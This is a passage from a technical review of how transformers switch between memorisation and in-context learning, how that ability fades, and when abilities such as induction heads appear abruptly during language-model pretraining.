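Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found a way to distinguish the two explanations. Each of $K$ items had a fixed label, +1 or −1. A prompt contained 100 labelled items and then a query, which was always a copy of one of them. The network could memorise the $K$ labels, or find the matching item in the prompt and use its label. A one-layer transformer memorised the labels when $K$ was far below about 10,000, but when $K$ was far above that, it learned to use the prompt and could also label new items.

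The researchers then simplified the network to two separate parts whose outputs add up. A feedforward part sees only the query and can memorise its label. An attention part looks for the copy, with $\beta$ measuring how strongly it attends to a match and $w$ how much the label it finds counts towards the answer. Early in training, these two parameters grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

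where $N$ is the number of items in the prompt. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the feedforward part gives to the wrong label. It starts near 0.5 and falls as this part memorises, which slows both rates. ($c_2$ also depends on the feedforward part and lies between 0 and 1.)

The attention part therefore has a training budget of $I_K = 2\int_0^\infty c_1\,dt$, and it succeeds only if this budget is larger than the time it would need if nothing were memorised. If the feedforward part lacks the capacity to memorise everything, $c_1$ never reaches zero, so the budget is unlimited and the attention part eventually succeeds. If the feedforward part can memorise everything, the budget is finite, and the outcome depends on how fast the attention part learns relative to memorisation.

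When the researchers trained the feedforward part alone, its budget was finite for every $K$ they tried between 500 and 50,000. It could have memorised five times as many items as the network had at the threshold, so limited capacity can't explain the threshold in this case.

The race also explains how the threshold depends on prompt length. The measured budget grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, and the time the attention part needs is proportional to $N$, so the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41, which means that doubling the prompt length made the threshold about 2.7 times as high. A limit on how many labels the feedforward part can store would not explain this dependence.

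Near the threshold, runs should succeed fairly early or not at all. To see why, suppose the attention part needs 1,000 units of time without competition, and $c_1$ decays exponentially:

| Total budget | Time until the attention part succeeds |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,390 |
| 1,100 | 2,640 |
| 1,010 | 4,660 |
| 990 | Never |

A run can succeed very late only if its budget is slightly above 1,000, and few runs will have such a budget. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items and found the two predicted groups, with few runs in between. The time the attention part needs depends exponentially on the starting value of $\beta$, so chance differences in the starting weights can put a run in either group. Kirsch and colleagues had earlier seen the same split with scrambled digit images.

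This is good evidence for a race between memorising and in-context learning in a small network, but the theory treats the two as separate parts that interact only through the loss. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other settings.

### Separate thresholds for speed and capacity

In the Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations, at different numbers of chains. The first threshold, about 94 chains, is the minimum for forming an induction head. The researchers trained 64 networks with 94 chains, varying only the random start. Some formed an induction head early, and the others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

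They then changed the speed of each competitor:

| Change | Effect on the first threshold |
|---|---|
| Slow down the learning of attention to the previous token | About 2 times as high |
| Tell the last feedforward layer which chain the sequence comes from | About 10 times as high |

The first change is strong evidence for a race because it altered only the gradients and left the network's capacity the same. The second is harder to interpret, because a network that already has the chain's identity can memorise faster but also has an easier problem to solve.

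The second threshold was at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks formed an induction head, generalised to new chains and later memorised the training chains. The time from generalising to memorising grew rapidly with the number of chains, $K$, roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(7{,}000 - K)^2}$$

By this formula, the general method should last about nine times as long with 6,000 chains as with 4,000. The predicted time becomes infinite at 7,000 chains, and the researchers suggest that networks with more chains than this never memorise. This is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A second estimate of the threshold, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, was about 5,000.

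Capacity probably sets this second threshold. In a simplified recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that looks up the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain hardly changed it. Storing the chains' probabilities therefore seems harder than telling the chains apart.

### In-context learning that fades

The loss of in-context learning in networks between the two thresholds is an example of transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can fade even when it is enough to solve the whole training task.

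Their 12-layer transformer received eight labelled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the prompt or memorise it. To test for in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless.

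Accuracy on this test rose and then gradually disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the decline. An earlier experiment with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Some of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

Adding layers had no consistent effect. Wider models and models trained on more characters lost in-context learning more slowly. Training on more images of each character raised its peak but made the decline steeper. A moderately skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed both its rise and its decline. With an extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared.

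Singh and colleagues describe transience as the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one. They found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does, could prevent in-context learning from declining for as long as they trained the model. Too much regularisation brought the decline back, though without memorisation taking over. Regularising only the feedforward layers or the image encoder also helped, but regularising only the attention layers didn't.

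Nguyen and Reddy's theory explains part of this. In their model, the attention part fades only if regularisation acts on it more strongly than on the feedforward part. Once in-context learning has formed, its strength $w$ settles where the benefit of a larger $w$ balances the penalty:

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $c_3$ measures how much error the memorising part still makes. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $w$ falls from 5.2 when $c_3 = 1$ to 1.7 when $c_3 = 0.01$ and 0.09 when $c_3 = 0.0001$. As memorisation slowly improves, a strong attention part reduces the error less, so the penalty shrinks it.

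This fits the finding that penalising the feedforward layers protects in-context learning. But Singh and colleagues also saw in-context learning fade without any regularisation, which the theory doesn't predict. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of a single penalty are hard to separate in larger networks.

### Strategies that share a circuit

The two strategies may also be less separate than in the race account. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers. Each prompt had two labelled images and a query, with characters drawn from 12,800 classes.

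The fully trained network still needed the prompt to use what it had memorised. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and Y had 25. In a test prompt, X comes with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X. A network that follows the prompt's pairings answers 25. The fully trained network answered 24, its memorised label, but it could do this only because 24 appeared in the prompt. When the memorised label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

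This strategy uses the same second-layer heads as in-context learning, but the first-layer heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. When the researchers inserted the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost exactly as it had with its original second layer, even at checkpoints where it was still using in-context learning.

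The shared part also helps in-context learning appear. When the labels changed at random between prompts, the network could answer only by using the prompt, and it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the fully trained network. This resembles the benefit of task mixing, except that here the help comes from a second way to solve the same task.

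The fully trained network had used in-context learning earlier, so its second layer might have retained some of that ability. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, while earlier and later ones didn't. Once a network had fully learned the memorising strategy, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced in-context learning.

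Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They describe it with a small mathematical model, which in a simplified version with single numbers is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left((1 - abc)^2 + \mu\right)(1 - dbc)^2 + \alpha\,a^2d^2$$

Here, $a$ is the first layer's role in in-context learning, $d$ is its role in memorising, and $b$ and $c$ are the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. In the full model, $d$ has more components than $a$ and takes longer to learn, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ reach 1 first. The loss is then $\mu$. If $\mu$ is positive, $d$ continues to grow, and the last term pushes $a$ back to zero. If $\mu = 0$, in-context learning already brings the loss to zero, so switching to memorising could not lower it further.

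The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will last if it can do the training task as well as memorising can. One disadvantage of in-context learning is that it has to match the query to a different image of the same character. When the researchers used the same image in the query and the context, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, accuracy also showed no sign of falling in the 12-layer set-up from 2023.

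Something similar may happen in language models. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads turn into function-vector heads, so there too a later strategy seems to reuse part of an earlier one.

### Fit against complexity

Other researchers explain the order of the strategies without referring to particular circuits. In their view, training first favours a simple solution that fits the data fairly well, then a more complex one that fits better.

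Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied this idea to the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, using a two-layer transformer. With few tasks, the network went straight to the stored-list solution. With a moderate number, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the stored list. With many tasks, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. These are the same three patterns that Gibson and colleagues found:

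| Study | Memorises directly | Generalises, then memorises | Keeps the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, linear regression | Fewer than 6 tasks | 16 to 128 tasks | 362 tasks or more |
| Gibson and colleagues, Markov chains | Fewer than about 94 chains | About 94 to 7,000 chains | More than about 7,000 chains (extrapolated) |

The number of tasks needed to keep the general method depends heavily on the experiment. Raventós and colleagues also used 8 inputs and 16 examples, but their threshold was over 16,000 tasks in the larger model, compared with at most 362 here. The two studies used different networks, noise levels and training schedules.

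Carroll and colleagues borrow their explanation from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ training examples, the theory favours the stored list over ridge regression when

$$n\left(\ell_{\text{ridge}} - \ell_{\text{list}}\right) > \left(\lambda_{\text{list}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}}\right)\ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of each solution and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters the solution effectively uses. If the gap in loss is 0.001 and the gap in complexity is 50, the preference switches after about 670,000 examples. Halving the gap in loss delays the switch to about 1.4 million.

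The researchers estimated the complexity of trained networks by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The stored-list solution became more complex as the number of tasks increased, and overtook ridge regression at about the point where transience began, as the theory requires. However, its complexity stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it may mean that the networks only partly learned the list.

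Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. The odds in favour of memorising after $n$ training steps are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma\,n^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss of the memorising strategy is, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex that strategy is. To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote each strategy as a computer program, compressed the code together with any stored tasks, and measured the size of the result. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$, and an exponent within $\Delta C$, come from fitting the formula to the trained network's predictions.

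Early in training, $n$ is small, so the simpler general method dominates. The first term grows with training, and memorising takes over when the two terms are equal:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

More tasks make the list more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. If $a$ were 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubled $\Delta C$ and halved $\Delta L$, the general method would last 16 times as long.

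Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on labelling items, and on estimating the proportion of each type of ball in an urn from a sequence of draws. With only three constants fitted for each set-up, it closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for numbers of tasks and training steps not used in the fitting. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. As predicted, the time until the general method faded grew faster than the number of tasks. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, which corresponded to a smaller penalty for complexity in the fitted formula.

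The formula covers only the period after the network has learned one of the two strategies, so it doesn't explain the initial plateau.

The race account also explains differences that the formula leaves out. The formula depends on the data and the amount of training, so two networks that differ only in their random starting weights should behave alike, but they behaved differently near the thresholds at 94 chains and 10,000 items. Slowing the gradient for one circuit doubled the first threshold for Markov chains, even though it doesn't change either solution's complexity or fit.

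The race account, by contrast, explains why one circuit develops first but not why another later replaces it. Gibson and colleagues combine the two ideas. In their account, speed determines which strategy appears first, and the network later switches if the other strategy has a lower loss and the network has the capacity for it. Most experiments can't separate the effects of speed and simplicity, because adding tasks makes memorising both slower and more complex.

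### What should happen with longer training?

The accounts agree that more training on a small set of tasks won't normally turn a memorising model into a general one. They differ on how long a general method lasts once a model has learned it:

| Account | When should the general method fade? |
|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | When regularisation weakens the in-context circuit and the network slowly memorises |
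| Gibson and colleagues | Between the two thresholds, but not above the second |
| Singh and colleagues (2025) | When a competing strategy reaches a lower loss |
| Carroll and colleagues | Eventually, for any finite number of tasks |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | After a time that grows faster than the number of tasks and may become infinite |

The clearest disagreement concerns models with many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for up to 2 million steps. When the number of tasks was above the threshold, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression, much like a model with an unlimited supply of tasks. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the time at which the model came closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. If this trend had continued, models with more tasks would have started moving away from ridge regression within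 the 2 million steps, but they didn't.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that, in the urn task, even models trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorising. They argue that this contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim, but the two results may be compatible, since they come from different tasks and a very slow drift could be measurable in only one of the experiments. The learning rate matters too. Wurgaft and colleagues gradually reduced it during training, and their last two measured switches came later than predicted.

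Carroll and colleagues don't know why their models keep using ridge regression above the threshold, when their theory predicts that the models should always switch to the stored list of tasks eventually. The networks may lack capacity, need more training or have become less able to change. Gradient descent also may not follow the Bayesian rule.

### Fading in pretrained language models

There is less evidence on whether in-context learning fades in models trained on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues (2023) didn't test large language models, and they noted that natural language has a large vocabulary and many rare words, both of which should delay any decline. In-context learning still faded when they replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, but the network was again small and trained on the artificial labelling task.

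In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether checkpoints of MultiBERTs, language models trained to fill in missing words, could use a word's position to tell whether it was a noun or an adjective. In "The gluck is wug", for example, "gluck" must be a noun even though nobody has seen it before. The researchers replaced the two unknown words with random vectors and trained a simple classifier to read the part of speech from the model's seventh layer.

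Accuracy on these unknown words rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The researchers call the ability to handle arbitrary new tokens structural in-context learning. They also report that it declined in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next word.

For familiar words, the use of context declined more slowly. In sentences with the words swapped, such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on a word's usual part of speech rather than its position. In normal sentences, the accuracy gained from context also shrank, faster for common words than for rare ones. This second result is weaker evidence of a decline, because context can add little accuracy once a word's own vector is enough to identify its part of speech.

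These experiments show that pretrained models can rely less on context as they store more information about words. They don't show that models lose the ability to learn a task from several examples, since working out a word's part of speech is a much simpler use of context. Random vectors may also become less like the model's real word vectors during training, which could explain some of the drop.

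In a small model trained on an artificial version of the task, Anand and colleagues prevented in-context learning from fading by regularly resetting the word vectors during training, so the model couldn't rely on what it had stored about each word. When they stopped the resets after a while, the model memorised common words but still used context for rare and new ones, which shows that the two strategies could coexist.

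## Do large language models show these plateaus during pretraining?

A language model's total loss falls quite smoothly during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The loss curve has few visible sudden changes apart from the early bump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads. Individual abilities often develop less smoothly. In open models with public checkpoints, the probability of a right answer can stay close to zero for thousands of training steps and then jump between consecutive checkpoints. Most of the evidence comes from simple tasks and from models with up to about a billion weights.

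### When an ability appears in Pythia

The Pythia models are useful here because each training run has 154 public checkpoints: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

They tested four abilities, each with a single prompt:

- **Copying:** the prompt contains a string, then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply.
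- **In-context repetition:** "atten-" and "tion" have appeared together earlier, and the model has to complete a second "atten-".
- **Pattern completion:** the model has to give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** the prompt mentions Mary and John, then has John give something to someone. The model has to answer "Mary".

The researchers counted an ability as present once the model's most probable next token was the correct one. They used a binary search to find when each ability appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, then searched the earlier half if the model was right and the later half if it was wrong. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model keeps an ability once it has acquired it, which they checked.

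Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but runs of the same size differed widely. All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million learned to copy, while some of the smaller models never did. Even small models learned in-context repetition early, but models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) often had not learned indirect object identification by the end of training.

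Within one run, the jump also came at different times for different prompts testing the same ability, so an average over many prompts would tend to rise more gradually than the curve for any single prompt.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what changes at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of one head. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt with that pattern forced on the same head, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. After doing this for every head, they selected the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most. (They left out heads that were turning into attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text.)

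Patching these heads at the same time recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the task required both. In the task with Mary and John, one head attended heavily to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" afterwards.

This is good evidence that the rest of the earlier network could already use the right information once attention supplied it. It is weaker evidence about why the attention pattern took so long to form. A pattern that points at "Mary" also contains much of the answer, which the later checkpoint had already found.

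The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. As a check, they compared the heads selected for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. On average, 23% of the heads selected for one prompt were also selected for another, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to find

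Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two tasks where it is known. One was the task with rows of coloured cells. In the other, the model reads a row of bits and outputs a second row, in which each bit is the parity of the input bits at a few fixed positions. For example, if an output bit depends on the second, fifth and eleventh input bits, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output bit is 0 because the number of 1s is even. The loss fell in separate jumps, one output bit at a time, in an order that varied between runs.

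The difficulty depended on both the length of the row and the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, the model learned every version of the task. With 16, it had most trouble when about half the bits mattered. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible sets of relevant bits follows the same pattern:

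| Relevant bits | 8 input bits | 16 input bits | 32 input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Half | 70 | 12,870 | about 601 million |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The main obstacle was learning which bits to attend to, rather than calculating their parity. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered a model's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000.

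In the coloured-cell task, where steering attention had a similar effect, the researchers counted the plateau as over when the loss fell below 1.3. Guessing among four colours gives a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so this threshold marks the first real improvement over guessing. Each batch had a fixed number of tokens, so longer rows meant fewer sequences per batch, which may partly explain why longer rows lengthened the plateau.

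More attention heads improved the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is a separate chance to learn a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. This may be why larger Pythia models acquire abilities earlier, but those models also differ in several other ways, including having more layers. Adding layers made the parity task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps, although one layer was enough.

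The researchers note that their Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities they studied were simple. The attention patterns in the two controlled tasks depend only on position. An induction head has to find a match by content, so its pattern may be hard to learn for different reasons.

### Why identical models can end up in two groups

If chance affects when an ability appears, it can also affect whether a finished model has it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low.

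This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs rises from 30% at one model size to 60% at the next. The average score rises from 27% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they will often see such a jump. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy grew more gradually.

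The successful group also had a real size threshold, appearing abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer in the experiments that varied width. But models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded.

Pretraining hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and replaced their last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture:

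| Model | Share of MMLU in training | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | Two groups: near 0%, and 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights | More than 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | Around 25% or more in every run |

With four options, guessing gives about 25%, so a score near 0% means the model isn't answering in the required format. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they have relearned the format, not in what they know about the subjects. The original models could already do the task, so this is also weaker evidence about how an ability first develops in pretraining.

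Some failed runs have settled on a different solution rather than remaining on a plateau, much like the runs that memorise in the race between memorisation and in-context learning. In another experiment, models learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" from examples that fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. With six layers, most of the 80 runs learned the structural rule and got 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, while some learned the word-order rule and got 0%. With three layers, the runs formed a single group at around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently.

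### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the sudden gains. If so, those gains should disappear under a continuous measure. But according to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found that 8% of the datasets with pronounced jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed them under a continuous measure.

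The binary search in Pythia also uses a threshold, because it looks for the point where the correct token becomes the most probable. But that token's probability also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

That is a good reply to the objection, but not a complete one. Probability is continuous, yet steady progress can still produce an S-shaped curve. If $z$ is the log odds of the right token, its probability is

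$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When $z$ rises from −9 to −3, $p$ goes from 0.01% to 5%, which is hard to see on an ordinary graph. An equal rise in $z$, from −3 to 3, takes $p$ from 5% to 95%. A model can therefore improve a lot while its probability curve looks flat. But if the second rise happens within 1,000 of 143,000 steps, the model can't have been improving at that rate all along, so learning must have sped up.

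The loss, $-\ln p$, shows progress better while the probability is low, and Zhao and colleagues used it to recheck their results. For addition, they used the highest loss on any token of the answer, and for MMLU, the loss on the answer. The runs still formed separate groups, and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model with 10% MMLU, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group ($p < 0.001$). On ordinary training text, the losses of the same runs formed a single group. So the scoring can't explain all the difference between runs. However, these measurements compare finished models and don't show how suddenly any one of them improved.

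### How many jumps add up to a smooth loss

An ability that appears suddenly may affect only a small share of tokens. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens that depend on ability $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss on those tokens, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \sum_k p_k\,\ell_k(t)$$

Suppose a model learns 100 abilities over 100,000 steps, one every 1,000 steps. Each affects 1% of the tokens and lowers the loss on them by 2 nats within 500 steps. This is a large drop for those tokens, but it lowers the overall loss by only 0.02 nats. Over the whole run, the overall loss falls by 2 nats in what looks like a nearly straight line, especially with some random variation between batches.

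Copying affects an unusually large share of tokens. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, an induction head could have predicted almost a third of the tokens. This probably explains why the total loss visibly changes when a model learns to copy, but not when it learns most other abilities.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such jumps without deciding in advance which ability to test. Looking at each token separately isn't always enough, because predicting one token can require several abilities that the model learns at different times. The researchers therefore also split each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions in the space of weights:

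$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \left(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$, and the directions $b$ are at right angles to one another. The first factor is the slope of the loss along a direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. If the weights move 0.1 along a direction with a slope of −3 and 0.2 along another with a slope of 1, the two directions contribute −0.3 and +0.2 to the change in the token's loss. The loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction.

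The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved strongly at some point in training, and added a correction for that curvature. For each direction, they then grouped tokens whose contributions changed similarly over time.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, for example, but did not pick out cases where the model had to carry a 1. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% when they used separate directions. With separate directions, 35.5% of the groups had a jump after step 1,000, when the total loss had already flattened, while none did with ordinary loss curves. Comparing the best groups gives the new method some advantage, because it produces groups for many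 directions and so has more chances to find a good one.

In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One such group contained cases where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

These results show that a smooth loss can hide jumps, but a jump along one direction isn't necessarily a jump in what the model can do. The ordinary loss on the same tokens was often smooth. The method also requires frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and the researchers haven't applied it to a large model.

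### Early and late changes in larger open models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in three larger models. A head counted if it attended to the token after an earlier match at least 50 times as strongly as to an average token:

| Model | First tested checkpoint with at least three induction heads | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | About 6 billion tokens | 2% |
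| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion weights | 20 billion tokens | 0.4% |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its weights for each token. It has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier.

The circuit kept changing after the ability appeared. Of all the heads that belonged to the first circuit or the final one, only about a third belonged to both. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE attended to the right token more than 150 times as strongly as average, but by the end of training this had dropped to three times or less. The heads responsible for copying can therefore change even when the level of copying stays steady.

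Some changes come much later in pretraining. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant information from the context, across 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. Their number stayed at around 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to a new level of 300 to 449. This looks like a plateau lasting more than half of training, but it comes from a single run. The paper notes that the abruptness of the rise may depend on that run's optimiser, data and learning-rate schedule.

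The label tasks of Gao and Gao also show a late change. They gave OLMo-2 models prompts with four different labels, each used only once, and counted how often the model still continued with a label. The 1-billion-parameter model did so for 60–73% of the prompts up to 315 billion training tokens, but for only 3–17% from 839 billion tokens onwards. The 7-billion model was already at 17% after 42 billion tokens, which fits the finding that larger models tend to acquire an ability earlier. With 30 prompts per condition, small differences mean little, but the drop in the smaller model is large.

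### Can the onset be forecast?

For induction heads, two training settings predict the onset surprisingly well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context lengths $C$ (tokens per sequence). They measured how strongly the best head attended to the token after an earlier match, and took the onset to be the point where this score began to rise. The number of updates until then was approximately

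$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by $B \times C$ gives the number of tokens:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 (as in Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

A larger batch therefore brings the onset forward in updates but delays it in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the factor $B \times C$, which varied enormously. But runs from three random starts gave similar onsets for each setting.

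Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B are consistent with the formula, which puts the onset at 0.8 billion training tokens. The head that ended up strongest showed no preference for the correct token after 0.5 billion training tokens, a preference of about 4 times the average after 1.1 billion, and 172 times after 6.3 billion. This isn't an independent test, because Aoyama and colleagues had already used Pythia models to support the formula.

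They also found that model size made no significant difference to the onset, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired abilities earlier. The two studies measure different things. A head can begin to attend to the right token long before the model answers a particular prompt correctly, and larger models may get from one to the other faster. This would also explain why the onset varies little between runs while the abilities appear at very different times.

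The effect of context length seems to contradict the small experiments, in which a longer prompt lengthened the plateau. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that, in ordinary text, the benefits of more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token in a longer context. The contradiction is smaller if training time is measured in tokens, because doubling the context cuts the number of updates by about a third but raises the number of tokens by about 30%.

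Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled two quantities:

- Frequency is how often a token A appears again after an earlier A B.
- Reliability is how often B follows when that happens.

They trained 60 models with different combinations and fitted a boundary between success and failure:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

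By this formula, a frequency of 10% requires a reliability of about 37%, and a frequency of 1% requires about 89%. Rare repetition can therefore be enough, but only if it is very reliable. In natural text, reducing the number of sequences with repeated pairs made the heads develop more slowly but did not significantly change when they began to form. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form.

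These forecasts apply to one known circuit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for a signal that doesn't require knowing the circuit in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Carroll and colleagues applied to in-context regression. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, $\varepsilon$, gets smaller:

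$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

(This leaves out a logarithmic factor.) If the loss near the best setting of a single weight is $w^2$, the weight can move by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in either direction, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, it can move by up to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means the weights can change more without raising the loss much, which researchers call greater degeneracy.

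Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts using position |
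| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

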